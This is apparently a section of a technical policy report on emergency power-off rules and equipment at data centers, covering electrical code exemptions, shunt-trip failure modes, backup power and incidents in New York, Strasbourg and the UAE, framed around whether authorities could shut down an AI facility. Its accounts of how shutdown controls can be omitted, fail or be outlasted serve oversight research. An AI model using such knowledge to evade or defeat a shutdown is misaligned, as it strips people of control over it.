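If the room contains a UPS, section 645.11 also requires the control to disconnect the UPS battery from its load. The section exempts sources of up to 750 volt-amperes, including batteries built into the computers. It also exempts plants that meet Article 685, which covers industrial systems that need an orderly shutdown. A server with its own small battery could therefore stay on for a while after somebody pressed the button without breaking this rule.

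Section 11.4.5 of NFPA 75 has nearly the same requirements and adds a rule that affects the choice between de-energize to trip and energize to trip. If the disconnecting means needs power to work, the fire alarm panel must monitor that power, and trouble signals must go to a constantly staffed location. The standard therefore allows a control that could otherwise fail silently, as long as staff are warned when its power fails, and it does not require the room to shut down when that happens.

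Section 11.4.5 also sets no conditions for turning the power back on. A button that meets it would stop the computers but might not keep them halted, because the section doesn't prevent an automatic restart. A large hall can have several zones with a control for each, as long as each zone can contain a fire or its smoke. An AI campus with dozens of halls could therefore comply without having one control that stops the whole site.

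### Building without the button

The simplest way to avoid section 645.10 is to give up the easier wiring that Article 645 allows. In an explanatory note drafted for the 2024 edition of NFPA 75, NFPA (2023) calls the article "permissive". A data center that meets all six conditions may still follow the ordinary rules for power, data and optical cables instead. It must have the usual breakers and switches, so staff can turn everything off if they know which ones to open and in what order.

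Many people who work with the code don't know that Article 645 is optional. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a building official who posts as jar546 admits to wrongly enforcing 645.10 for years. Designers sometimes objected, but none pointed out that their wiring met the ordinary rules and so did not need the article. The NANOG post also says that most people, including licensed electricians, have the rule backwards. If both are right, some data centers have an emergency power-off button only because nobody involved knew it was optional.

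The disconnecting means in 645.10 is optional because Article 645 only permits "alternative wiring methods" where a room meets its conditions. But 645.10 is worded as a flat requirement, so an inspector who read only that section would reasonably take it as mandatory.

A builder who wants both the easier wiring and no button can use the exception for a *critical operations data system*. The code defines this as a computer system that has to run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. The last of these covers almost any commercial data center, including one that trains AI models, since the owner only has to show that the business needs the computers to stay on. The site can then omit the remote control if it meets five more conditions:

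1. It has an approved procedure for cutting the power and stopping the air movement in the room or zone.
2. Qualified staff are available at all times to advise emergency responders and tell them how to disconnect the equipment.
3. It has a fire detection system that senses smoke.
4. It has an approved fire suppression system that suits the room.
5. The cables under any raised floor comply with specified rules for that space.

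The first two conditions rely on staff, rather than a button, to cut the power. That works only if the staff are still on site, know the procedure and can safely reach the switches. In a bad fire they may not be able to reach them, and the building may stay live for a long time, as firefighters found at a data center in Strasbourg in 2021.

A system with critical operations status must also have surge protection and *selectively coordinated* breakers. Selective coordination means that a fault opens only the nearest upstream breaker and leaves the rest of the room running. Most owners of such sites would want both features anyway, because they help keep the computers on.

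Where NFPA 75 applies, it requires a disconnecting means even if the builder has opted out of Article 645. It waives the remote control under almost the same five conditions as Article 645, but the waiver is open to any computer room, whether or not its operations are critical.

| Builder's choice | Remote control under the electrical code | Remote control if NFPA 75 also applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wiring | Optional | Required, unless the room meets NFPA 75's five conditions |
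| Easier wiring | Required | Required |
| Easier wiring, with the critical operations exception | Optional | Optional if the room also meets NFPA 75's five conditions |

A well-staffed company with good fire protection can satisfy both NFPA 75 and Article 645 without an emergency power-off button, so a government that wanted to be able to stop an AI facility could not count on finding one there.

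### The 2011 revision

The data center industry lobbied for the critical operations exception, which dates from the 2011 edition of the electrical code. In the 2008 edition, which Solar365's *645-Information Technology Equipment* reproduces, Article 645 "shall apply" where a room meets the listed conditions. Because the disconnecting means was one of those conditions, a builder could in principle avoid the article by leaving out the disconnect, though that would probably have been hard to explain to an inspector. The 2008 edition also called for the controls at the main exit doors, where people could mistake them for a door release.

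In 2007, members of the Uptime Institute and AFCOM, an association of data center managers, began working together to change this. They looked for contacts inside NFPA and researched the history of the button. They complained that people pressed it by accident or as sabotage, causing what the Institute's founder called "a corporate heart attack".

The 2011 edition made most of the changes they wanted. It added the exception and, as IEEE notes, allowed the control to be outside the computer room. Many existing rooms kept their buttons by the door, which was still permitted.

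These campaigners represented people who lose money when the button cuts the power, so they were not neutral, but their case was reasonable. In most rooms a false trip is more likely than a fire in which the button matters, and the five conditions give firefighters some of what the button gave them. However, shutdown is slower under the revision because a person has to carry out the procedure.

### The 2026 edition

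The next change was to the numbering. In the 2023 edition, the six conditions are in section 645.4. According to NFPA's *Working Draft of NEC Code-Making Panel 12 Meeting Output* (2024), the panel moved a list of cross-references from 645.3 to 645.4 because the code's style manual reserves sections ending in ".3" for reconditioned equipment. This moved the six conditions to 645.5. The panel deleted the list as redundant when it met again in October 2024. In the second draft from NFPA (2024), the section that held the list is gone and the conditions are in 645.5.

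The new edition's requirements are almost the same in substance as those in the 2023 text. The panel widened the third condition to cover measurement, control and laboratory equipment because quantum computers need it. It also updated the references to the rules for data and optical cables. The critical operations exception kept all five of its conditions, with new cross-references. Jar546, comparing the 2023 text with the draft, warned other officials not to assume that the new edition had tightened the rules on power-off. A builder who uses ordinary wiring can still opt out of Article 645.

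### Vehicle chargers get a stricter rule

Panel 12 also writes the rules for charging electric vehicles, and it was stricter there. The 2026 edition requires an emergency shutoff for permanently connected vehicle chargers, even if the installer uses ordinary wiring methods.

The panel's first draft of a new article on charging forklifts, golf carts, electric boats and similar vehicles also sets an unconditional requirement. Any charger rated above 60 amperes or 150 volts to ground must have an ordinary isolating switch, not an emergency control. People must be able to reach the switch easily, and workers must be able to lock it in the off position.

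The panel also stopped limiting the definition of "remote disconnect control" to Article 645 because it intended to use the term elsewhere in the code. The term refers to a device that operates a switch from a distance through a relay.

The different treatment makes sense. Members of the public use vehicle chargers, often with no staff nearby, whereas Article 645 restricts access to computer rooms to the people who operate them. A mistaken shutoff also delays a driver by only a few minutes, but it can cost a data hall's owner a great deal. But the charger rule shows that the code can make an emergency shutoff compulsory when the panel thinks the danger to people justifies it. Legislators could cite that rule as a precedent if they came to see an AI system as a danger to people outside the building.

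### Cutting the power when gas is released

Some data centers fight fires with gas, which leaves no water on the equipment. A detection system automatically releases the gas to fill the whole room. NFPA 75 requires the power to all electronic equipment to go off when this happens, because the gas gradually leaks away and a live fault could then restart the fire.

This rule comes closest in either document to an automatic stop, because nobody has to press a button. It has a broad exception that lets the equipment stay on if the owner's risk assessment shows a need for continuous power. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer, the assessment may cover economic loss and damage to reputation as well as safety-critical functions such as air traffic control. The 2013 edition had the same rule and exception, and both remain in the current text, which NFPA reproduces in its 2026 proposals.

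An owner who keeps the power on must post signs at every entrance to the computer area warning that equipment will remain live after the gas release or after someone disconnects the main electrical supply. Firefighters would then know about the live equipment before they enter.

The rule could soon matter more for AI facilities, because Kaiser has also proposed that any room with two or more racks of at least 50 kilowatts should have a gas system. Kaiser argues that pipes and cables around liquid-cooled racks obstruct sprinkler water, and that the equipment in an AI rack now costs more than $8 million. Kaiser's company installs gas systems and would gain from the change. If the committee accepts the proposal, AI halls that follow NFPA 75 would have an automatic power cut by default. Their owners would have to justify turning it off, and many would probably try to because the equipment is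 so expensive.

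## How an emergency power-off circuit works and why it trips by mistake

When a person or a gas-release system starts a shutdown, an emergency power-off circuit uses a small signal to open several large circuit breakers. Schneider Electric's *Understanding EPO and its Downtime Risks* (2015) uses the term for a control that powers down either one piece of equipment or an entire installation from a single point. A power distribution unit can therefore have its own button, separate from the one by the door.

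### From the button to the breakers

In Liebert power cabinets, pressing the button activates a 24-volt relay. The relay sends current to a *shunt trip*, a coil that opens a circuit breaker when it receives power. This opens the cabinet's main input breaker and cuts power to everything the cabinet feeds. If a room has several cabinets, one button typically has to shut down all of them.

APC, another maker of data center power equipment, sells an emergency power-off button box with nine contacts. Eight send the shutdown signal to power and cooling units, and the ninth can operate the shunt trip of a separate breaker. An installer can put a box at each exit and link the boxes with network cable, so that pressing any button stops every connected device.

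Cutting the incoming power does not shut down computers on a UPS, because the UPS responds as it does to a blackout and keeps them running on its battery. Nova Electric's *Emergency Power Off (EPO) Option for Galaxy Series UPS Systems* therefore describes an arrangement in which the button's signal also trips a breaker in the battery circuit. Some UPS units have their own shutdown input. According to the manual for one small model, *Smart-UPS X 2000/2200/3000 VA*, a signal at this input switches the unit off without transferring to battery, and someone then has to restart it by hand.

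The breakers that an emergency power-off signal trips differ even within one product line. On the 20-, 40- and 80-kilowatt versions of the Symmetra PX UPS, the signal trips both a battery breaker and the breaker that feeds the unit, according to APC. On the 100-kilowatt version, it trips only the battery breakers, and the owner has to add a shunt trip upstream to cut the incoming power. If the installer misses this, the UPS could remain connected to a live supply after someone presses the button.

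The button usually stops the cooling too, as the codes require. *Define E-Stop Requirements*, a page from a server manual, also recommends wiring a thermostat to the button's shunt trip, so that the computers lose power if the room gets too hot. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off*, the instructions for a university server room, lists other automatic triggers, including smoke, underfloor fire and underfloor water.

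After a shunt trip opens a breaker, the breaker stays open until someone resets it by hand. Dahlen, in *Introduction to the Shunt Trip Circuit Breaker*, an engineer's guide to industrial equipment, considers this the shunt trip breaker's greatest benefit, because a technician can find out what happened before the power returns. In the San Diego server room, staff also need a key to reset the system. When everything works, pressing the button leaves the computers off until the system is reset.

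It can be hard to tell afterwards that someone pressed the button. Dahlen warns that many breakers look the same after a shunt trip as after an overload, and the smaller Symmetra PX units do not record an emergency power-off in their event log. If a technician resets the breaker while the shunt trip still has power, the breaker opens again at once. The shunt trip's coil needs current for only a fraction of a second, and it can overheat if someone leaves the signal on for days.

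### When a control wire breaks

The alternative to a shunt trip is an *undervoltage release*, a coil that holds a breaker closed and lets it open when the coil loses power. Pressing the button cuts off the coil's current, whereas in a shunt trip it starts the current. The two designs respond to most faults in opposite ways.

| What happens | Shunt trip | Undervoltage release |
|---|---|---|
| A control wire breaks or a fuse blows | Computers stay on, and the button no longer works | Computers go off |
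| Control power fails | Computers stay on, and the button does not work until power returns | Computers go off, unless stored energy covers the gap |
| The two wires to the button touch | Computers go off | Computers stay on, and the button no longer works |
| The breaker jams | Computers stay on | Computers stay on |

Engineers worry most about broken wires and lost power supplies. *Emergency Power Off* (2022), a design note from the American electrical manufacturer MTE, says the traditional shunt-trip circuit "is not fail-safe". A loose wire or blown fuse can disable it weeks or months before anyone needs it.

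The shunt trip nevertheless appears to be the usual choice in data centers. MTE calls it the traditional circuit, Liebert includes it in the shutdown provisions on all its standard power conditioning systems, and the server manual specifies it too. Dahlen reports that breakers designed to trip on a lost signal are rare in industry. The undervoltage release is readily available, however, at least for larger breakers. Schneider Electric's *Third Party Battery Circuit Breaker Requirements* allows either kind of coil on a UPS battery breaker, and the small Smart-UPS works with either kind of button contact. This evidence comes from manufacturers' designs and one engineer's experience, not from a count of installed circuits.

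The emergency stop in a typical data center may be energize-to-trip, meaning its control circuit needs power to trip, so pressing the red button may do nothing if that circuit has failed.

Designers have good commercial reasons for this. MTE describes the shunt-trip circuit as simple, relatively cheap, rugged and not prone to accidental tripping. Dahlen suspects that designers avoid the alternative because holding back a spring-loaded mechanism takes a lot of power. In a data center, the alternative's false trips are probably a stronger reason, because an owner who has paid for two complete power paths will not want a fifty-cent fuse to shut down both.

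MTE addresses false trips by storing energy in the undervoltage circuit. A capacitor of reasonable size can hold the breaker closed for about 15 seconds, which covers brief sags and the roughly ten seconds a backup generator typically needs. But a large site can take up to 30 seconds to move its load to the generators, so the capacitor might run out first, tripping the breaker and causing a shutdown during a routine blackout. Powering the coil from the UPS would avoid that, but a UPS fault could then trip the breaker.

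A shunt trip has the opposite weakness, since it can fail to open the breaker during a blackout. Dahlen gives the example of a factory that has lost power and whose generator is still starting. An operator presses the emergency stop, but the breaker stays closed because the shunt trip draws its power from the dead supply. The operator then resets the button, and when the generator comes on, the machines start up with people beside them. An undervoltage release would have opened the breaker as soon as the power failed.

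Suppose that a control circuit breaks once in 20 years on average. With a shunt trip and a test every year, the circuit is broken about 2.5% of the time, because a test finds a break six months after it happens, on average. If nobody tests the circuit for ten years, the chance that it is broken by the end is 39%. With an undervoltage release, each break causes a false trip instead, so a campus with 40 such circuits would lose a hall twice a year on average.

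NFPA 75's requirement to monitor the control power helps with a shunt trip, but the wire between the button and the coil can be broken even when the supply is working. A full test would reveal a break, but it also switches off the computers, so an owner who wants to avoid an outage is tempted to postpone it. NREL's *Continuity Operations Plan* (2024) records that the US energy laboratory had to verify its emergency power-off as the last step of a data center upgrade that had already caused many planned outages.

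Even a careful company like Intel could rank a dead emergency power-off button as a low risk. *Data Center Facilities Risk Management* (Kambar, Nolan and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of Intel's data centers with nearly 900 items, including whether staff have labeled and tested the emergency power-off. Intel scores each risk from 1 to 4 on severity, frequency, difficulty of detection and recovery time, then multiplies the four scores. A button that can shut down a whole facility by mistake gets 4 for severity. A dead button shuts nothing down by itself, so an auditor could reasonably give it 1. Its total could then be at most 64 out of 256, which is in Intel's lowest band.

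### How often people press it by mistake

The most widely quoted figure comes from a 2010 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for Emerson Network Power, which sold UPS equipment. Koty reports in *Tips on Avoiding Emergency Power Off Disconnects in a Data Center* that 95% of the 453 respondents, who were responsible for data center operations in the United States, had suffered an unplanned outage in the previous two years. Of those, 51% blamed at least one outage on "Accidental EPO/Human Error".

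That category includes accidental presses of the emergency power-off button, but also other mistakes, such as unplugging the wrong server or skipping a step in a procedure. The survey therefore shows only that at most about half of the respondents with outages had lost power to a mistaken press, and the true share could be far lower.

Miller (2007), in *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button*, reports older but more specific counts from UPS vendors, which Richard Sawyer, an engineering consultant, presented at a data center conference. One vendor recorded 20 incidents involving the EPO button between January 2002 and June 2003, or 13% of all UPS failures in that period. Another vendor found that the button accounted for 26% of failures due to human error, often when suppliers, delivery people or cleaners were in the room.

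If the second vendor's share held for the Ponemon respondents, roughly one in eight of those with outages would have had one caused by the button within two years. This estimate is crude because it combines two unrelated samples. The vendors' figures are also given without the number of sites they cover, and Sawyer was arguing against the button.

Newer surveys do not settle the matter. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Unplanned data center outages slightly less common, but still a challenge* (2013) reports that Ponemon repeated its study in 2013 with 584 respondents, and that 48% cited the same mixed category. The three-point drop is small enough to be chance. Ponemon Institute's *Data Center Downtime at the Core and the Edge* (2021) lists "human error" among the causes but does not mention the button.

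Accidental presses may well have become rarer since 2010. Mission Critical Magazine's *Re-evaluating Data Center Availability in 2016* credits the first Ponemon study, among other efforts, with making owners more aware of buttons that were badly placed or lacked covers or labels. The 2011 code revision also let owners move or remove the buttons. But nobody seems to have published a separate count of accidental presses to confirm this.

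Sawyer said "a large number" of presses were sabotage. On April 15, 2007, a disgruntled technician hit the button at the data center that controlled California's electricity grid. Officials said the outage could have disrupted power across the western United States if it had happened during business hours instead of late on a Sunday.

At a financial institution that managed $3 trillion, a delivery person trying to open a door found a gray button and a red one, and pressed the red one. The company lost hours of service. Sawyer also showed a photograph of a button protected only by a sticky note that read "do not touch".

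### The New York subway failure of 2021

On the evening of Sunday, August 29, 2021, a single press of an emergency power-off button stopped half of the New York subway. The button was on one power distribution unit in the Rail Control Center, the building from which staff direct the trains. New York State hired two engineering firms, HDR and WSP, to investigate. Mass Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* and AP's *NYC subway breakdown blamed on power off button being hit* give their account of the evening:

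- At 8:25 p.m., the voltage of the city's electricity supply dipped for a few milliseconds. Staff found that several pieces of mechanical equipment in the control center had stopped, and they worked to restart them.
- At 9:06 p.m., someone pressed the button. All the equipment connected to that power distribution unit lost power.
- At 10:30 p.m., 84 minutes later, staff reset the unit's breakers.
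- At 11:15 p.m., all the control center's systems were working normally again.

The investigators found a "strong possibility" that someone pressed the button by accident, because its plastic guard was missing. They did not publicly identify the person. Bloomberg's *NYC subway failed because someone pushed the wrong button* (2021) reports that they also found the grid dip too short to cause the failure by itself.

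Officials at first gave a different explanation. WABC's *Gov. Kathy Hochul on 'unprecedented' subway outage* (2021) reported that the control center's systems had failed to return to grid power after the dip, that no alarm had warned managers, and that the backup batteries had run out at 9:14 p.m. It likely took so long to reset a few breakers because a button press and a dead battery look much alike to people who have lost power, though HDR attributed the delay to poorly organized maintenance and the lack of a proper system for monitoring the power distribution.

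The control center lost its signals and its communications with the trains. Governor Kathy Hochul said the next morning that the failure had affected 83 trains on the L line and lines 1 to 7 (MTA transcript, *Governor Hochul Directs Review of System Breakdown That led to Subway Service*, 2021). Five trains stopped between stations with more than 550 people on board. Conductors had to walk through the cars to tell passengers what was happening.

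Emergency crews led two evacuations. In two other cases, passengers climbed out on their own and walked through the tunnels, where the rail that powers the trains was still live. The transit authority then had to cut power to four trains in the Bronx, which left the people on them in the dark without air conditioning. Firefighters searched the tracks for passengers before service could resume. Hochul said trains could have been running by midnight without that search, but full service did not return until about 1:30 a.m.

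A stopped train is safer than one moving without signals, but the stop left hundreds of people in tunnels, and some of them walked into worse danger than they had left. Although the control center's computers posed no hazard to anyone in the building, switching them off put people several miles away at risk because the trains depended on them. Anyone with authority to cut power to an AI data center would need to know whether it served a control room like this one.

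The engineers recommended reorganizing the control center's maintenance, installing a modern system to monitor the building's equipment, and adding circuits to give all the electrical load an alternative supply where feasible. Hochul ordered a review of the transit authority's other control centers. The authority's acting head, Janno Lieber, also called for measures to keep people from hitting the wrong button, according to CBS New York's *Officials*.

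Most of these remedies limit the effects of a mistaken press instead of preventing one. The extra circuits also keep equipment with a second supply on when someone presses the button on the first unit, even if the emergency is real. To switch that equipment off, staff would have to know about the other supply and cut it too.

### Covers, pins and removal

A hinged plastic cover is the cheapest protection, and it might have prevented the New York train shutdown. It keeps people from bumping the button and makes them pause before pressing it, yet lifting it in a real emergency takes only about a second. Recessing the button into the wall has a similar effect, though neither measure would stop deliberate sabotage.

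Labels may be even better value, because they help with both kinds of failure. Koty, who managed data centers for Thomson Reuters, recommends signs that explain what the button does and when not to press it, in every language people in the room might speak. A clear label would probably have prevented the delivery person's mistake at the bank, and it also helps a stranger find the right control during a fire.

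Protections that add steps are a harder choice because they can also hinder a real emergency shutdown. Koty modified the buttons at one company so that nobody could press them without first pulling out a safety pin. Sawyer's rule was "Make it accessible, but don't make it easy", and Miller reports that Sawyer wanted activation to take several intentional steps. Someone who knows about the pin can pull it quickly, but a firefighter wearing thick gloves in a smoky room may not notice it. A key would be worse because it might be missing. Each added part can also break. If an installer wires two buttons so that both must work, and each fails 1% of the time, the stop fails about 2% of the time. Voting between several channels can reduce that added risk, but it requires more equipment.

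Sawyer also suggested separate buttons for the power distribution units, the cooling and the supply from the UPS. If someone then pressed the cooling button by mistake, the computers would stay on, at least until they overheated. In a fire, though, someone would have to press all three.

Alarms and cameras deter people from pressing the button. Sawyer wanted an alarm on the cover to make people stop and think about their careers. That is a sensible way to deter a bored contractor, but it could also make a junior employee hesitate while a colleague is being electrocuted. The San Diego instructions handle this well by telling people to contact staff first, but to press the button without hesitation if there is danger and no staff are available.

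A delay would give staff time to cancel a mistaken press. With a 30-second countdown and a loud warning, the person who had mistaken the button for a door release could get help before the computers went off. But the countdown would also leave an electric shock victim in contact with live power for 30 seconds, which could easily be fatal. Schneider Electric requires a trip delay of zero on UPS battery breakers and warns that any other setting could cause death or serious injury, so a designer would have to put any countdown earlier in the circuit. A delay therefore suits a shutdown that protects equipment, or one that a regulator orders, much better than a button that protects people in the room.

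None of these measures repairs a broken control wire. An owner who spends only on preventing false trips may end up with a button that has a cover, a label and a camera but doesn't work.

Removing the button eliminates mistaken presses. Intel's auditors look for chances to do this at every site, and according to EC&M, owners who qualify for the critical operations exception may remove existing buttons. Without the button, staff have to open the right breakers by hand, including those for the UPS battery and any bypass. This can take minutes, while a person touching a live cable may have only seconds.

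## Why a building can stay live after its supply is cut

At a large data center, opening the right breakers by hand can take much longer than a few minutes, because the utility line is only one of several sources of power. If someone disconnects that line first, the other sources take over as they would in a blackout. BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), a report by France's industrial accident investigators on a fire in Strasbourg, describes a data center as self-sufficient in energy. To make one electrically safe, people have to cut the main supply, keep the generators from running and let the batteries discharge.

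Stopping the computers is easier than making the building safe. If the racks contain no batteries of their own, opening the breakers just upstream of them stops the computers, because current from the grid, the generators and the UPS all passes through those breakers. But firefighters who want to spray water need every cable, cabinet and battery in the area to be dead.

### Where the energy remains

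The running times below are typical, and vary with the size of the equipment and the load on it.

| Source | Typical running time | How to disconnect it |
|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 12 hours or more on stored fuel, longer with deliveries | Stop each engine and block its automatic start |
| UPS batteries | A few minutes to about 20 minutes | Open each battery's breaker |
| Batteries in racks | Up to a few minutes | Switch off each battery shelf |
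| Capacitors in racks | Less than a second | Wait |
| Site-scale batteries | One to four hours | Stop the inverters and open their breakers |
| On-site gas turbines or fuel cells | As long as gas arrives | Close the gas valve and open each unit's breaker |

**Generators** last longest of the usual backup sources, and they start automatically. Their controls detect only a loss of voltage, so a deliberate cut starts the engines just as a blackout does. Each engine starts from its own battery, without outside power. To prevent a start, a technician normally has to switch each engine's controls to "off".

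US officials already rely on data centers being able to keep their computers running off the grid. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Department of Energy told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026). PJM, which runs the grid in the Mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, has made a proposal that relies on the same ability. It would let PJM force large users onto their generators in an emergency, or make them use less power, unless they had brought their own supply to the grid (Spotlight PA, 2026).

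The ability to run without the grid also hinders an authority that wants to stop the computers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), reports that on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. It lists backup power among five problems that could defeat an order to shut down an AI system by cutting its electricity. However, these events tested only whether the backup works. In a deliberate shutdown, people could also stop the generators if they could reach them.

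**UPS batteries** last longer under a lighter load. In a 2N hall, each UPS normally carries half its rated load or less, so a battery rated for 10 minutes at full load would last more than 20. A battery stays charged if nothing draws current from it. Opening its breaker protects the equipment downstream, but the battery's terminals remain live, often at several hundred volts.

**Rack-level storage** is harder to shut off from a central control. Some operators put a shelf of batteries in each rack that can power the servers directly for up to a few minutes. Because the shelf is downstream of the building's breakers, the rack keeps running if an emergency power-off circuit opens only those breakers. The circuit would also have to signal every shelf. These shelves are probably too large for the electrical code's small-battery exemption, so where Article 645 applies, the emergency power-off button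 would have to disconnect them too.

Nvidia's GB300 rack, introduced in 2025, also stores energy in capacitors, which smooth rapid changes in its processors' power draw. The capacitors hold about 65 joules for each of the 72 GPUs, roughly 4,700 joules in all. A rack that draws 130 kilowatts would use that up in about 0.04 seconds, and even 20 times as much would last less than a second. The capacitors therefore make no practical difference to a shutdown, although a technician who opens a power supply too soon could still get a shock.

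**Site-scale batteries** fill containers outside the building. According to an unnamed source in Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), gas turbines cracked at Colossus, the Memphis computing facility of the AI company xAI. The source said the system now includes batteries that smooth out power swings and reduce strain on the turbines.

Batteries like these could keep a site running alone only if they were large enough and had the right kind of inverter. A battery sized to smooth a tenth of the load would shut down if it suddenly had to carry the whole load. A *grid-following* inverter copies an existing voltage and stops when that voltage disappears, which makes it a de-energize-to-trip device. A *grid-forming* inverter creates its own voltage and can keep running without the grid.

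A data center with an **on-site gas plant** can stay live after its utility line is cut. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that Occam Edge, a firm that analyzes infrastructure risks, tracks 12 projects whose main supply is on site, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. To stop such a plant, someone has to close a gas valve or disconnect the generating units. Even then, backup generators may keep the building live. In July 2026, a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and ran on backup diesel generators.

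The order of the steps matters too, because the generators start if the utility lines are opened first. Suppose the 10 MW hall with 20 UPS modules and 10 generators has two utility lines and a separate battery for each module. Isolating every source takes 32 operations, or about half an hour for one technician at a minute each. If the technician blocks the generators and then opens the lines, the work takes 12 minutes, and the batteries run down in perhaps another 20. Opening the 20 battery breakers would take one technician about as long, so it would save little time, but a larger crew could save a lot.

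### The Strasbourg fire of March 10, 2021

OVH, a French cloud company now called OVHcloud, had four working data center buildings in Strasbourg, named SBG1 to SBG4. Two 20,000-volt lines supplied the site, with diesel generators and rooms of lead-acid batteries as backup.

The fire started at 00:35, when a UPS in SBG2 and its batteries, in a separate room, began to burn almost simultaneously. According to Data Center Dynamics, OVH's founder, Octave Klaba, told customers in a video that the supplier had replaced many parts in one of the burning UPS units the day before. BEA-RI could not establish the cause. Sensors near the UPS had recorded unusual humidity, but the investigators could not tell whether the moisture was real or a measurement error.

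Most of the times below come from BEA-RI:

- At 00:35, the fire alarm sounds. A guard finds thick black smoke two minutes later.
- At 00:42, OVH calls the fire service, which alerts the electricity utility at 00:52.
- At 00:58, the order goes out to cut the site's power. The first firefighters arrive a minute later.
- At 01:13, OVH staff cut the backup power to SBG2.
- At 01:20, the utility crew arrives, according to the fire service. BEA-RI puts this at 01:27.
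- At 01:28, OVH staff cut the backup power to the other three buildings.
- At 01:50, the utility disconnects the site remotely from a substation upstream.
- At 02:14, there is still current in SBG2, which is now completely ablaze.
- At 03:28, the fire service records the site as disconnected.
- At 10:02, the fire is out.

The sources disagree about when the site was without current. *OVH data center fire (2021) report* (Donelan, 2022), a mailing-list post summarizing press coverage of the fire service's findings, quotes the firefighters as saying that current was still present in the UPS units at 03:28. The timeline in BEA-RI's report shows no current on the site from 03:28, but elsewhere in the report the investigators estimate that the site was electrically safe from 02:30, when large-scale use of water began.

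The utility estimated that the batteries would last about 20 minutes after the grid and generators were off. That fits the current found at 02:14, which was 24 minutes after the substation cut. If the UPS units were still live at 03:28, they had stayed live for 98 minutes after the cut. This is plausible, because a battery drains slowly once the servers it powers have burned or switched off. Fire crews would be wise not to treat an estimated running time as proof that a battery is dead.

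### Why the cut took so long

Nobody could cut the power quickly from within the site. The fire service found that the site had no general cut-off, while BEA-RI says only that it had none that people could easily reach in a fire. *OVHcloud's data center fire* (Data Center Dynamics, 2022) reports that data centers commonly leave out an obvious switch because someone might trip it by mistake.

The utility could not easily make up for the missing switch. Before its crew arrived, it said they could not work on the secondary substation that fed SBG2 because OVH owned it. When the crew arrived, the fire had made that substation too dangerous to approach, and they did not get permission to disconnect the site at the customer's intake either, so the only place left to cut the power was the upstream substation.

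An earlier remote cut would not have been enough by itself, because the generators were set to start automatically, even during a fire. If the utility had cut the lines at 00:58, the generators would probably have started and kept the site live. OVH staff had to disable them first, and finished at 01:28. A remote cut at that point would have ended the site's supply 22 minutes sooner.

While they waited, firefighters faced electric arcs more than a meter long around the power room door, according to the fire service's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?*. They could not safely use much water, so they began with a single hose. Several customers told Data Center Dynamics that their services kept running well into the night as the building burned.

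Nobody was hurt, but the fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the 12 rooms in SBG1. About 3.6 million websites were unavailable at the worst point. The delay in cutting the power contributed to the damage, but so did SBG2's wooden floors, openings that let smoke spread quickly, and lack of automatic fire suppression. BEA-RI notes that an automatic system can apply water before anyone has cut the power, without putting a firefighter at risk of electrocution.

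The investigators also found the public water supply inadequate, but they thought a better one would probably not have saved SBG2 because crews could not have used it soon enough. In its formal reply, OVH (2022) disputes part of this finding, saying that the fire service had two hydrants available, not one as BEA-RI describes.

OVH first responded defensively to the fire service's report. According to the coverage that Donelan quotes, the company declined to answer in detail while it worked with insurers and government agencies, and pointed out that the report did not come from a data center expert.

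OVH's reply to BEA-RI four months later was more constructive. The company wrote that it was setting up procedures to cut the power quickly and had rewritten its electrical documents so that fire crews could understand them. Fire services had also visited all its sites within four months of the fire.

OVH was also working on remote cut-offs for individual zones, to avoid cutting power to customers in parts of a site unaffected by an incident. Staff should be less reluctant to use these controls, since a mistake would disrupt fewer customers. But OVH did not promise a single control for a whole site, so a complete shutdown might still require someone to operate several.

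### The strike on an AWS site in the UAE

On March 1, 2026, firefighters in the United Arab Emirates shut off both the supply and the generators at an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data center. Objects had struck the site at about 4:30 p.m. local time, causing sparks and a fire, according to the company's statement in Capacity's *AWS UAE data centre hit by flying debris amid regional attacks* (2026). Later reports identified the attack as an Iranian drone strike. The case shows that a fire department can shut off both main power sources at a modern site, but AWS did not say in the statement how long the shutdown took or mention the UPS batteries.

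TechRadar's *AWS UAE data center hit by outage following military strikes* reports that AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. The site's computers were in effect halted until people outside the company allowed a restart.

AWS divides each cloud region into *availability zones*, groups of data centers that are meant to fail independently. Its notices, copied by the outage tracker IsDown (2026), listed virtual servers, databases and storage volumes in the struck zone as unavailable. AWS expected recovery to take several more hours and advised customers who could not wait to start replacements in another zone or region from saved copies of their data. Cutting the power had stopped the building, but customers with copies elsewhere could run the same software again.

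By March 2, a second UAE zone had also lost power, according to Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026), a status page from a software company that uses AWS. Errors had increased in AWS's Bahrain region. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), another customer's status page, relayed a new estimate that recovery would take at least a day because it required facility, power and safety assessments. On March 3, Red Hat reported that most of the underlying services were still offline.

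Recovery took far longer. Amazon's damaged data centers in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). AWS then announced that it could not restore resources and data held only in the struck UAE zone, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that AWS also could not restore data held only in Bahrain, where the damage exceeded what it had designed its services to withstand.

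The permanent losses probably came from the physical damage, since data on a storage drive normally survives losing power. The first days of the outage better indicate the effects of the shutdown itself. Even without structural damage, a building that has had a fire needs safety checks before anyone restores its power.

### Batteries remain a hazard after disconnection

A technician can stop a generator, but a disconnected battery still contains chemical energy. On March 20, 2021, ten days after the main Strasbourg fire, firefighters returned to the site because another UPS battery room was burning. Removing batteries is also dangerous and led to the 2025 fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon.

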